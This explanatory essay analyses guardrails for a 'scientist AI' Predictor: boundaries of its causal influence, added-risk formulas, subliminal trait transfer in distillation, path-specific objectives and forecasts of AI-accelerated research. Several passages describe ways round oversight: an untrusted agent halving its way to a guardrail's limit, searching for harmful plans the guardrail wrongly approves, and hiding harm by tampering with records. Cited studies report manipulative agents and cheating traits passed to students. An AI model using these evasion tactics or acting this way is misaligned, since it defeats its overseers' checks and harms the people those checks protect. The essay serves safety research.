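The narrowest definition of "the system" is the machine in the data centre. But its answers reach readers, its web searches leave records on other companies' servers, and developers may train new models on what it writes. When Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to ask about a world that the scientist AI doesn't affect, they left open how many of these effects to remove, and a forecast can depend heavily on that choice.

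### Six places to draw the line

Take the earlier bank, with its 3% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and 45% if they panic. The scaffold is about to publish a forecast of 40%, which would certainly cause a panic. In earlier examples a refusal to answer was harmless. Here, three other things could also start a panic, independently of one another:

- Depositors know that the scaffold usually answers questions about banks. If it refuses this one, there is a 20% chance that the refusal alarms them.
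- While working on the answer, the scaffold ran dozens of web searches about the bank. There is a 10% chance that traders notice the searches and spread a rumour.
- Other lenders use a small credit model that its developer trained on the system's earlier answers. There is a 10% chance that it turns against the bank and the lenders pull out.

The bank also uses the scientist AI to block fraudulent transfers. Without that protection, the bank would have a 5% chance of failing even if depositors stayed calm.

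If the chance of a panic is $p$, the chance of failure is $0.03 + 0.42p$. When the scaffold withholds the forecast, the three remaining causes give $p = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.35$, so the chance of failure is about 18%. The table extends the calculation to wider boundaries. Each row also removes any effects on the bank that earlier rows remove.

| What counts as the system's influence | What the imagined world still contains | How strange that world is | Chance of failure |
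|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The published forecast and all its effects | Not at all, since it is the actual world | 45% |
| The number released | A visible refusal, the searches, the credit model | Hardly, since scaffolds refuse some questions anyway | 18% |
| Its being read | The searches, the credit model, an answer that nobody opens | Slightly, since somebody asked for the answer | 11% |
| Readers' actions | The same, but with readers who believe the forecast and do nothing | Very, since frightened people leave their money in the bank | 11% |
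| Tool calls | The credit model | Slightly, since the system could have answered without searching | 7% |
| Models trained on its answers | LawZero and the bank's fraud protection | Fairly, since lenders would be using something else | 3% |
| The organisation that runs it | An AI industry without LawZero | Very, since years of history would differ | 5% |

The last step raises the estimate because some of the organisation's influence was protecting the bank, so widening the boundary does not always make the result more reassuring.

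The guardrail's comparison in the 2026 design removes a single answer, but Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor by comparing the guarded system with one that never answers. If the scaffold never answers anything, its refusal to discuss this bank gives no new information, so the bank's chance of failure falls from 18% to 11%. Both comparisons leave the searches and the credit model in place.

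### How far answers move their readers

The reading boundary matters only if readers respond to what they read. The best evidence on this comes from studies of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

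Relative to that group, ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by about 13. In the last experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so a measurement of one system's influence on readers may not hold for another.

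Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems in their experiments to persuade. A Predictor has no such instruction, so the 13 points don't estimate the effect of a forecast. Their result on message length is more relevant to a Predictor. In the first experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and a human's writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. They conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster.

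A bare "40%" gives readers very little information. But under the 2026 design, the system can also return the chain of statements it used to reach the number. A long explanation full of facts is much closer to what moved people in the experiments. If the scaffold withheld the number but still published the explanation, an intervention on $\widetilde{Q}$ would miss most of the effect, because $\widetilde{Q}$ doesn't include the explanation. The narrowest boundary should therefore include any text published with the number.

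"Reading" also has to cover programs. A forecast that no person opens can still reach a trading program that sells the bank's shares.

### Traces left before the answer

In the 2026 design, the scaffold can call tools other than the Predictor, including an untrusted AI agent. These calls can affect the world before anybody sees an answer. A web search shows the search company what somebody is investigating. Code that runs on a rented server leaves a log and a bill. If the scaffold downloads a document from the bank's own website, the bank may notice.

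The traders can see the searches whether the scaffold publishes 40%, 3% or nothing, so changing or withholding the answer doesn't remove the searches' effect on them. The guardrail's check on the answer therefore can't catch that effect, just as it couldn't catch the heat in the server room.

If one of the searches revealed that the bank's auditor had resigned, the forecast should use that fact, so pretending that the searches never happened would go too far. The user needs a forecast for a world in which the search results reached the Predictor but the traders saw nothing of the searches.

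LawZero could make that world real by having the scaffold search a stored copy of the web, but a stored copy goes out of date, and this week's news may matter most for a bank. LawZero could instead have the guardrail check each search before the scaffold runs it. Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail for actions needs a conservative default to compare each action with. For a search, the obvious default is not to run it.

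### Models that learn from the system

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest using a powerful scientist AI to produce narrow systems for particular sciences. Developers would train these on synthetic data from the larger system or by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. The narrow systems would inherit some of the larger system's ability to generalise, but their knowledge would be limited to their own field. The lenders' credit model is a commercial version of this idea.

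A developer who wanted to keep the system's opinion of this bank out of the credit model might delete every training record that mentions banks. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this could fail, because a student model can pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it.

In an experiment reported in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers (described in Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*). They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

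Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary sentences. They instructed a copy of the model GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, then discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A second copy, trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases, chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral copy. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the gain was still 18 points. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

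More complicated traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, they steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it couldn't win honestly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

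One of their experiments is especially relevant to a system that publishes probabilities. They trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a skill that the student models could not already have had. They then trained the students on text from the teacher that was unrelated to this skill. A student that learned from the teacher's chosen words picked up the format of the answers but none of the skill. Another student, which learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words or word fragments, could explain 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The result may not carry over to a scientist AI, because it would publish probabilities of statements rather than of next words.

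Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model.

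Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also varied how much the teacher and student had in common. When both started as the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in different orders, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

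For a scientist AI, the risk is greatest if LawZero makes its narrow systems from copies of the Predictor, and much smaller if an outside developer trains an unrelated model on the published answers. The Predictor could have a slant that no single record reveals, such as a habit of overestimating how easily lenders panic. Deleting the records about banks might leave that slant in the remaining records.

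Better filters may help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming performance on the intended task. Comparing whole datasets might also reveal patterns that can't be seen in individual records. In Tang and colleagues' small models, random sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared kept 40% to 92% of the effect, although the share was much lower in a second family of models.

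Drawing the boundary by origin would be safer. A model would fall inside the boundary if any of its training data came from the system, whatever the data looked like. Gisler and colleagues similarly suggest tracking where data came from and testing the teacher model itself for unwanted traits.

Someone still has to decide what would replace the removed model. If the lenders would otherwise have used a model trained on old loan records, its output might have been just as likely to turn unfavorable to the bank, and the chance of failure would stay near 7%. The widest boundary raises the replacement problem that Hudson and Treutlein described. The 5% in the table is based on the assumption that the bank would have had no equivalent fraud protection without LawZero, and it does not account for where LawZero's engineers and funding would have gone instead.

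### Cutting a path instead of a variable

Each cut so far removes a whole stage, but a user may want to keep some readers' reactions and remove others. Suppose a regulator will lend the bank emergency cash after reading a forecast of 40%. With the loan, the bank has a 1% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 20% chance if they panic. Publishing the forecast makes them panic, so the chance is 20%. The regulator wants to know how well the loan would work if the forecast did not affect depositors.

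Setting the released number can't answer this, because the number reaches the regulator and the depositors alike. The question calls for a path-specific effect, a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It measures how a change in one variable affects another when the change travels only along chosen causal paths. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a version for AI safety. For the bank, the quantity is

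$$P\big(Y_{q,\,W(\bar{q})}\big)$$

where $Y$ is the bank's failure, $q$ is the forecast of 40%, $\bar{q}$ is a default release, and $W(\bar{q})$ is what depositors would have withdrawn after the default. The regulator responds to the real forecast, while the depositors behave as if the scaffold had released the default.

The answer depends on the default. If it is a refusal, there is a 35% chance of a panic, and the bank has about an 8% chance of failing. If it is a forecast of 3%, which depositors ignore, only the searches and the credit model can start a panic, and the chance is about 5%.

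Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for training agents that might otherwise manipulate people to earn more reward. In one example, an agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice-cream cone by a short path and 1 point for taking a long one, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the designers score the agent as though the person had stayed on the path, it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

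Their second test involved a simulated service that recommends articles. When they scored the recommenders as though users' tastes had followed a default course, users' actual tastes drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused it, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless too. The same caution applies to forecasts, because depositors can still withdraw their money even if the calculation leaves out their reaction.

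Path-specific answers are also hard to check. If the regulator and the depositors both learn of the forecast from the same newspaper, the calculation involves a world where the newspaper printed the forecast for one and not for the other. Sending the regulator a private letter comes close to this, but regulators may react differently to a letter than to a front page. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify these effects over more than one time step, although further assumptions can compensate for this in a simulation.

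They suggest three ways to estimate what the default would have led to. In the bank example, a forecaster could simulate the depositors' reaction to the default, use a rule for how withdrawals normally develop, or assume that withdrawals stay at their present level. Simulation did slightly better than the other two in the recommendation test. LawZero's Predictor would need extra training for any of them, because the 2026 requirements cover only questions that set a released number.

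### Matching the cut to the question

A depositor deciding whether to move their savings before the forecast comes out needs the actual chance of failure, 45%, with nothing removed. An auditor who wants to know how sound the bank is would leave out panics the system causes but keep the fraud protection, since the bank really has it, and get 3%. An official deciding whether to allow publication has to compare 45% with 18%. A historian studying what LawZero has done to banking needs the widest cut, which gives 5%, however speculative that figure may be.

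The scaffold should therefore publish a forecast with a condition that names the cut, as in "3%, if this system's answers, its searches and the models trained on its answers cause no panic". If it cuts only some paths, it should also state the default. For rain in Montreal, every cut gives practically the same number, so the scaffold can omit the condition.

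## Estimating the harm of an answer that is treated as having no effect

A guardrail has to predict what an answer will do once people read it, so it fails if its query includes the counterfactual premise that nobody will read the answer. Suppose a bank has a 3% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 45% chance if an alarming forecast makes them panic. If the query includes the premise that the answer is deleted unread, the Predictor gives the bank a 3% chance of failing whether the scaffold releases a forecast of 40%, a forecast of 90% or no forecast. No release appears to add risk, so the guardrail approves them all. The scaffold therefore has to drop the premise when it asks about harm.

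### One copy answers and another judges

The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues uses two copies of the system. The first answers the query on the premise that its answer has no effect. The second works without that premise and estimates whether showing the finished answer to people would cause harm or break an ethical rule. If it judges that it would, the scaffold withholds the answer. The same network can serve as both copies because the Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

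One of their examples is an election forecast. Suppose the answering copy gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning if nobody sees the forecast. The judging copy then estimates whether publishing that figure would influence the vote.

The judging copy can veto the 70% forecast but can't change it. If it could, it might try 65%, then 60%, until it found a number with acceptable effects, and the published forecast would no longer be an honest estimate. A veto gives it much less influence, but it could still mislead the public by blocking only the forecasts that would hurt one party, even if every published forecast were an honest estimate.

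The same paper describes a guardrail that handles a vague safety rule by considering the rule's plausible interpretations and estimating the chance that an output violates at least one of them. If that chance is above a threshold, the scaffold rejects the output. The paper doesn't specify how to separate harm that an answer causes from harm that would have happened anyway. If a bank already has a 10% chance of failing, a guardrail that blocked answers whenever the total risk was above 5% would block every answer, including a weather forecast.

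### The risk that a release adds

The 2026 design makes this separation by comparing two interventions. In one, the scaffold releases the number $q$, and in the other it releases nothing. Bengio and colleagues define the added risk as

$$\Delta\mathrm{rel} = \Big[\operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q} = q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q} = \text{noprediction})\big)\Big]_+$$

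Here $H$ is the named harm, $c$ is the context, and $\widetilde{Q}$ is the release for this one question. The logit of a probability $p$ is the natural logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if the added risk is at or above a threshold $\alpha$.

Suppose that the chance of harm is 1.0% if the scaffold stays silent and 1.2% if it releases the answer. The added risk is

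$$\ln\frac{0.012}{0.988} - \ln\frac{0.010}{0.990} \approx 0.18$$

A guardrail with $\alpha = 0.1$ withholds this answer, and one with $\alpha = 0.2$ releases it. For the bank, releasing the answer raises the chance of failure from 3% to 45%, which adds about 3.3 to the log-odds of failure, so both guardrails withhold it.

Log-odds measure relative changes when a harm is rare. Going from one in a million to 1.2 in a million also adds 0.18 to the log-odds, and so does going from 50% to 54.6%. A fixed $\alpha$ is therefore strict about unlikely disasters and fairly lenient about harms that are already likely.

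This strictness has a limit. A probability of zero has infinitely negative log-odds, so Bengio and colleagues raise any probability below a small number $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ before computing its log-odds. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1%, an answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in two thousand would appear to add no risk. The designers would have to set $\varepsilon$ well below any probability that matters.

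### Twenty small risks

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the guardrail approves a release that adds 0.18, and it will approve nineteen more releases like it. If the additions sum, the odds of harm rise about 40-fold, which raises a 1% chance of harm to 29%.

The scaffold can include the history of earlier queries in the context, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the earlier releases raise the chance of harm both with the answer and with silence. By the eleventh release, the chance of harm is 6.0% with silence and 7.1% with the answer. The difference is still 0.18.

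For this reason, Bengio and colleagues add a separate condition on everything the system releases:

$$a_H(Q) = \Big[\operatorname{logit} P_n\big(H \mid \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q} = \gamma_Q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} P_n\big(H \mid \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q} \equiv \text{noprediction})\big)\Big]_+ \le A_{\text{safe}}$$

This compares a system that follows the guarded policy $\gamma_Q$ on every question with one that never answers. It uses the ideal posterior's probabilities, and people choose the limit $A_{\text{safe}}$. A limit of 1 would allow a 1% chance of harm to rise to 2.7%. The twenty releases together add 3.7, so they exceed this limit even though each passed its own check.

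Even a perfect Predictor could fail this condition, so Bengio and colleagues list it as an extra assumption, which somebody has to check or accept for each harm and each way of using the system. In their example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, severe harm might take many replies over a long period, each leaving the user slightly more vulnerable. They use the example to argue that a bad Predictor would have to misjudge a great many replies for this harm to occur. But the harm could also occur with an honest Predictor if each reply really did add less than $\alpha$.

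They suggest treating $A_{\text{safe}}$ as a budget to divide among the releases. A budget of 1 spread evenly over 1,000 releases allows 0.001 each. If the chance of harm is about 1%, each release may raise it by one thousandth of a percentage point. A Predictor that writes probabilities with ten binary digits can't represent a change smaller than about a tenth of a point. It would need about 17 digits, and estimates accurate enough to justify them. Keeping a running total is more practical than an even split, since most answers, such as forecasts of rain, would use none of the budget.

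Either method needs a rule for how risks combine, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. Depositors might ignore either a forecast that their bank is weak or a forecast that the national deposit-insurance fund is short of money, but panic if they see both. The query history does help here, because the guardrail can take the first forecast into account when it checks the second.

The budget also resets with each new Predictor. The condition covers only the current Predictor's releases, so any lasting effects of earlier versions count as part of the background. If five successive versions each used up a budget of 1, and the effects lasted, a 1% chance of harm would rise to 60%.

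### When silence is harmful

The formula treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, though Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs a separate analysis where withholding carries its own risks. Suppose a hospital asks about a combination of drugs, and 10% of the patients would come to harm without an answer. A careless answer would reduce this to 8%, and a good one to 1%. The guardrail approves the careless answer because it compares each answer with no answer rather than with a better one.

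A harmful refusal also makes other releases look safer by comparison. In the earlier example where the refusal, the web searches and the credit model could each start a panic, the bank had an 18% chance of failing even if the scaffold withheld its forecast. Suppose a milder forecast would make the chance 20%. This forecast adds about 2.1 to the log-odds of failure relative to a bank whose depositors stay calm, but only 0.13 relative to the refusal, so a guardrail that uses the refusal as its baseline, with $\alpha = 0.2$, releases it. This may be the right decision once depositors have learned to fear refusals, but a different policy could have prevented that fear.

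One such policy is to refuse some harmless questions at random. If the scaffold withholds ten answers in every thousand because they are dangerous and another ninety at random, only one refusal in ten is due to danger, but users lose ninety useful answers.

Random refusals would also provide evidence about the risk of harm when the system stays silent. The guardrail depends on this baseline as much as on its estimate for the release. If the Predictor overestimates the odds of harm by a factor of two in both cases, the error cancels. But if it puts the baseline at 1.1% when the true figure is 1.0%, a release that raises the risk to 1.2% appears to add 0.09 to the log-odds of harm instead of 0.18, and a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.1$ lets it through. A system that answers nearly everything would have few refusals to learn from, making such an error hard to correct.

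The baseline for the overall condition is even harder to estimate, because it is a world where the current Predictor never answers anything. Once hospitals and banks rely on the system, no recent records will describe such a world.

### Checking the number that goes out

The definitions of the added risk and the guarded policy use different numbers, which for the bank could be 3% and 41%. If engineers checked the number from one definition and released the number from the other, the guardrail would approve 3%, which has no added risk, but the scaffold would publish 41%, which has an added risk of 3.3.

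The scaffold can fix this by running the harm check on the exact number it would release. It should first find the forecasts that stay correct after release, then choose one by its audited criteria, and only then run the check.

The guardrail's estimate of harm is a prediction too, and publishing it can have effects. Suppose the scaffold explains that it withheld a forecast because the forecast would have raised the bank's chance of failing from 3% to 45%. Depositors might panic at the explanation. The check covered only an unexplained refusal, so the explanation would need its own check. Publishing the result of that check would require another, and so on. The chain ends if the scaffold keeps its harm estimates private and reveals only whether it will answer.

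Even these decisions reveal information. Suppose an untrusted AI agent wants to move money through as many transfers as the guardrail will allow, up to 1,000. By halving the remaining range after each decision, it can find the limit in about ten attempts. The scaffold could limit the number of attempts or judge a series of similar plans as one plan.

### Bounds on the true probability of harm

The 2026 guardrail and its overall limit both rely on an average over theories. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, aimed to bound the probability of harm under the true theory. It compares the problem to a committee of equally credible experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the other members can pull the result below the correct estimate. Using the highest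 estimate avoids this, because it can't be lower than the correct one.

Real theories aren't equally credible, so the paper takes their posterior weights into account. The simplest result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed process. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. If a reassuring theory has 90% of the weight and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while an alarming one has 10% and predicts 50%, the products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses 50%. If more data reduce the alarming theory's weight to 1%, the reassuring theory has the higher product and the guardrail uses 1%. With enough data, the chosen number is never below the true probability, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

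Real observations are rarely independent. The bound quoted earlier in connection with realizability doesn't need independence, but it often exceeds 100%, which makes it useless. A tighter version works as follows:

1. Rank the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest.
2. Keep each theory that has at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
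3. Use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

If $\kappa$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the result never falls below the true probability of harm. For a prior of 1/1,024 and $\delta = 0.05$, $\kappa$ must be below about 1 in 20,000.

These results assume that the true theory has some prior weight, that the theories can be put in a numbered list, and that somebody has specified the harm. They also use exact posterior weights, which a trained network can only approximate.

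The two approaches can disagree sharply. Suppose a theory with 0.1% of the weight predicts that releasing an answer will certainly cause a disaster, while the other theories put the risk at 1% whether or not the scaffold releases it. Averaged over all the theories, releasing the answer raises the risk from 1.0% to 1.1%. This is a relative increase of slightly less than 0.1, so a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.1$ releases the answer. The 2024 method keeps the first theory and puts the risk at 100%.

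An experiment in the paper shows how this caution can reduce reward. An agent repeatedly chose among the ten arms of a simulated slot machine, without knowing which of 1,024 possible vectors determined the payouts. If a payout was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended. The researchers tested several guardrails, running 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls with each. With a very small $\kappa$, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a $\kappa$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

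Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities did badly when it allowed any pull with a risk of up to 10%. Over 25 pulls at 10% each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. The 2026 design addresses this accumulation of risk with its overall limit.

The cautious method has an advantage when a plan might interfere with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit them equally well, so more data can't separate them. A plan that would cause harm and hide it looks dangerous under the first theory and safe under the second. With a small enough $\kappa$, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the records first fail, so it can use the higher estimate to block the first attempt at tampering. If an attempt succeeds, the false records will favour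 the wrong theory.

### Whether a program can decide what is harmful

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no program can always determine whether another program will harm people. Their proof builds on the earlier result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running that program would harm people.
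2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if $T$ stops. Harm could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and concludes that nobody can guarantee its containment. The proof also assumes that running a Turing machine $T$ can't hurt anybody, because $T$ is isolated from the world. It therefore leaves out the physical effects of computing, such as the heat in the server room.

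The result rules out a check that always finishes and is always right about every program, but a guardrail doesn't have to meet that whole standard. It can block any program whose safety is uncertain, though this will block some harmless ones. It can also check only whether a program does something harmful within, say, its first million steps, which can be determined by an isolated test run. A probabilistic guardrail handles the program in the proof without deciding whether $T$ stops. If it gives $T$ a 30% chance of stopping, it estimates about a 30% chance that running the program will cause harm, and blocks it.

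Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They doubt that a machine could work within such restrictions and still help with problems like epidemics and climate change. In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, they claim only that "total containment" is impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't rule out practical safety work.

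*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but says developers could build models entirely from operations already proved to be aligned. It would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes part of the argument about containment. Containment depends on how a machine computes as well as on what it outputs, because a machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give an innocent answer. Rice's theorem, a general result about undecidable properties, covers only the outputs. Fox still suspects that containment in this wider sense is undecidable.

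For LawZero's guardrail, confident mistakes are the more practical concern. Bengio and colleagues argue that these become rare as training continues, but only among the queries that the system would normally receive. An agent trying to get past the guardrail would search for plans that it wrongly approves. If the guardrail wrongly approved one harmful plan in a million, an agent with a copy of the guardrail could test ten million harmful plans and expect about ten to pass.

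## Forecasting AI progress and governance when the system is a cause

A forecast about AI itself can lead to opposite decisions depending on whether the imagined world includes the scientist AI. Suppose the probability that AI systems will do most AI research by the end of 2028 is 0.6 if laboratories use the scientist AI and 0.3 if it is removed. A government is considering a €35 million programme of inspections and retraining, which would prevent €100 million of damage if AI takes over most of the research and would otherwise achieve nothing.

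A minister who reads 0.3 as a forecast expects the programme to prevent €30 million of damage and cancels it. The Predictor's 0.3 is correct for a world without the system, but the minister's world includes it. There the probability is 0.6 and the programme would prevent €60 million of damage on average, so cancelling it costs the country an average of €25 million. The minister may also prepare for the wrong things, because the government needs people who can audit the scientist AI's guardrail, whereas in a world without the system laboratories would need people to check their research agents.

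The 0.6 is also conditional. Suppose it assumes that laboratories use the system both to check their agents and to answer research questions, and that no new law intervenes. If they used it only as a guardrail, the probability might be 0.5. If laboratories saw a published forecast of 0.6 and concluded that their rivals were about to automate, they might spend more and raise the probability to 0.7. If a legislature responded to the same forecast by limiting automated research, the probability might fall to 0.4. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI risk as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because what builders and governments do changes the risk. Their actions also change the chance of automation.

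### How much AI now speeds up AI research

These probabilities are invented, but there is now good evidence that AI is a large cause of AI progress in at least one company. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains their findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

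METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

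METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. If the guess is right, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one (1 + 0.2 × 0.9) instead of 1.9 times.

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, shows why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

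Better algorithms come from researchers' labour $L$ and from the compute $C$ they use for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start of a doubling, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021 to 2024 figure. He finds, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though he notes some colleagues disagree.

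The 2028 question is about the whole field, for which the evidence is weaker. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. None of the systems involved was a scientist AI. If one arrived in 2027, many research agents would already be in use, and laboratories that lost it could use those instead. The real gap between "in use" and "removed" could therefore be much smaller than 0.3, even if the gap for AI as a whole is large.

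Human experts have found this kind of progress hard to forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. There were already signs of acceleration in April, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves, fitted to past data, predicted later data, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration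 over the next year.

A scientist AI might do better than these experts, but a good record on ordinary forecasting questions would be limited evidence of that. Contests between AI systems and expert human forecasters mostly use questions on topics such as elections and prices. These questions resolve within months, and the contestants' answers barely affect the outcomes. A system could win every such contest and still misjudge how its own answers will change AI research by 2028.

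### A threshold that a forecast can cross

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) builds a forecast into its threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

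On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

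A good reason to let expectations count is that a benchmark shows faster progress only after somebody has done the research and trained the model, so a rule based on the benchmark alone would always take effect late. Anthropic conceded in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed one acceleration only afterwards.

Once expectations count, though, a forecast has consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. The policy's measures include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, and an outside review of the company's risk reports. A change in an estimate from 1.9 to 2.1 can trigger all of this before anything has happened in the laboratory.

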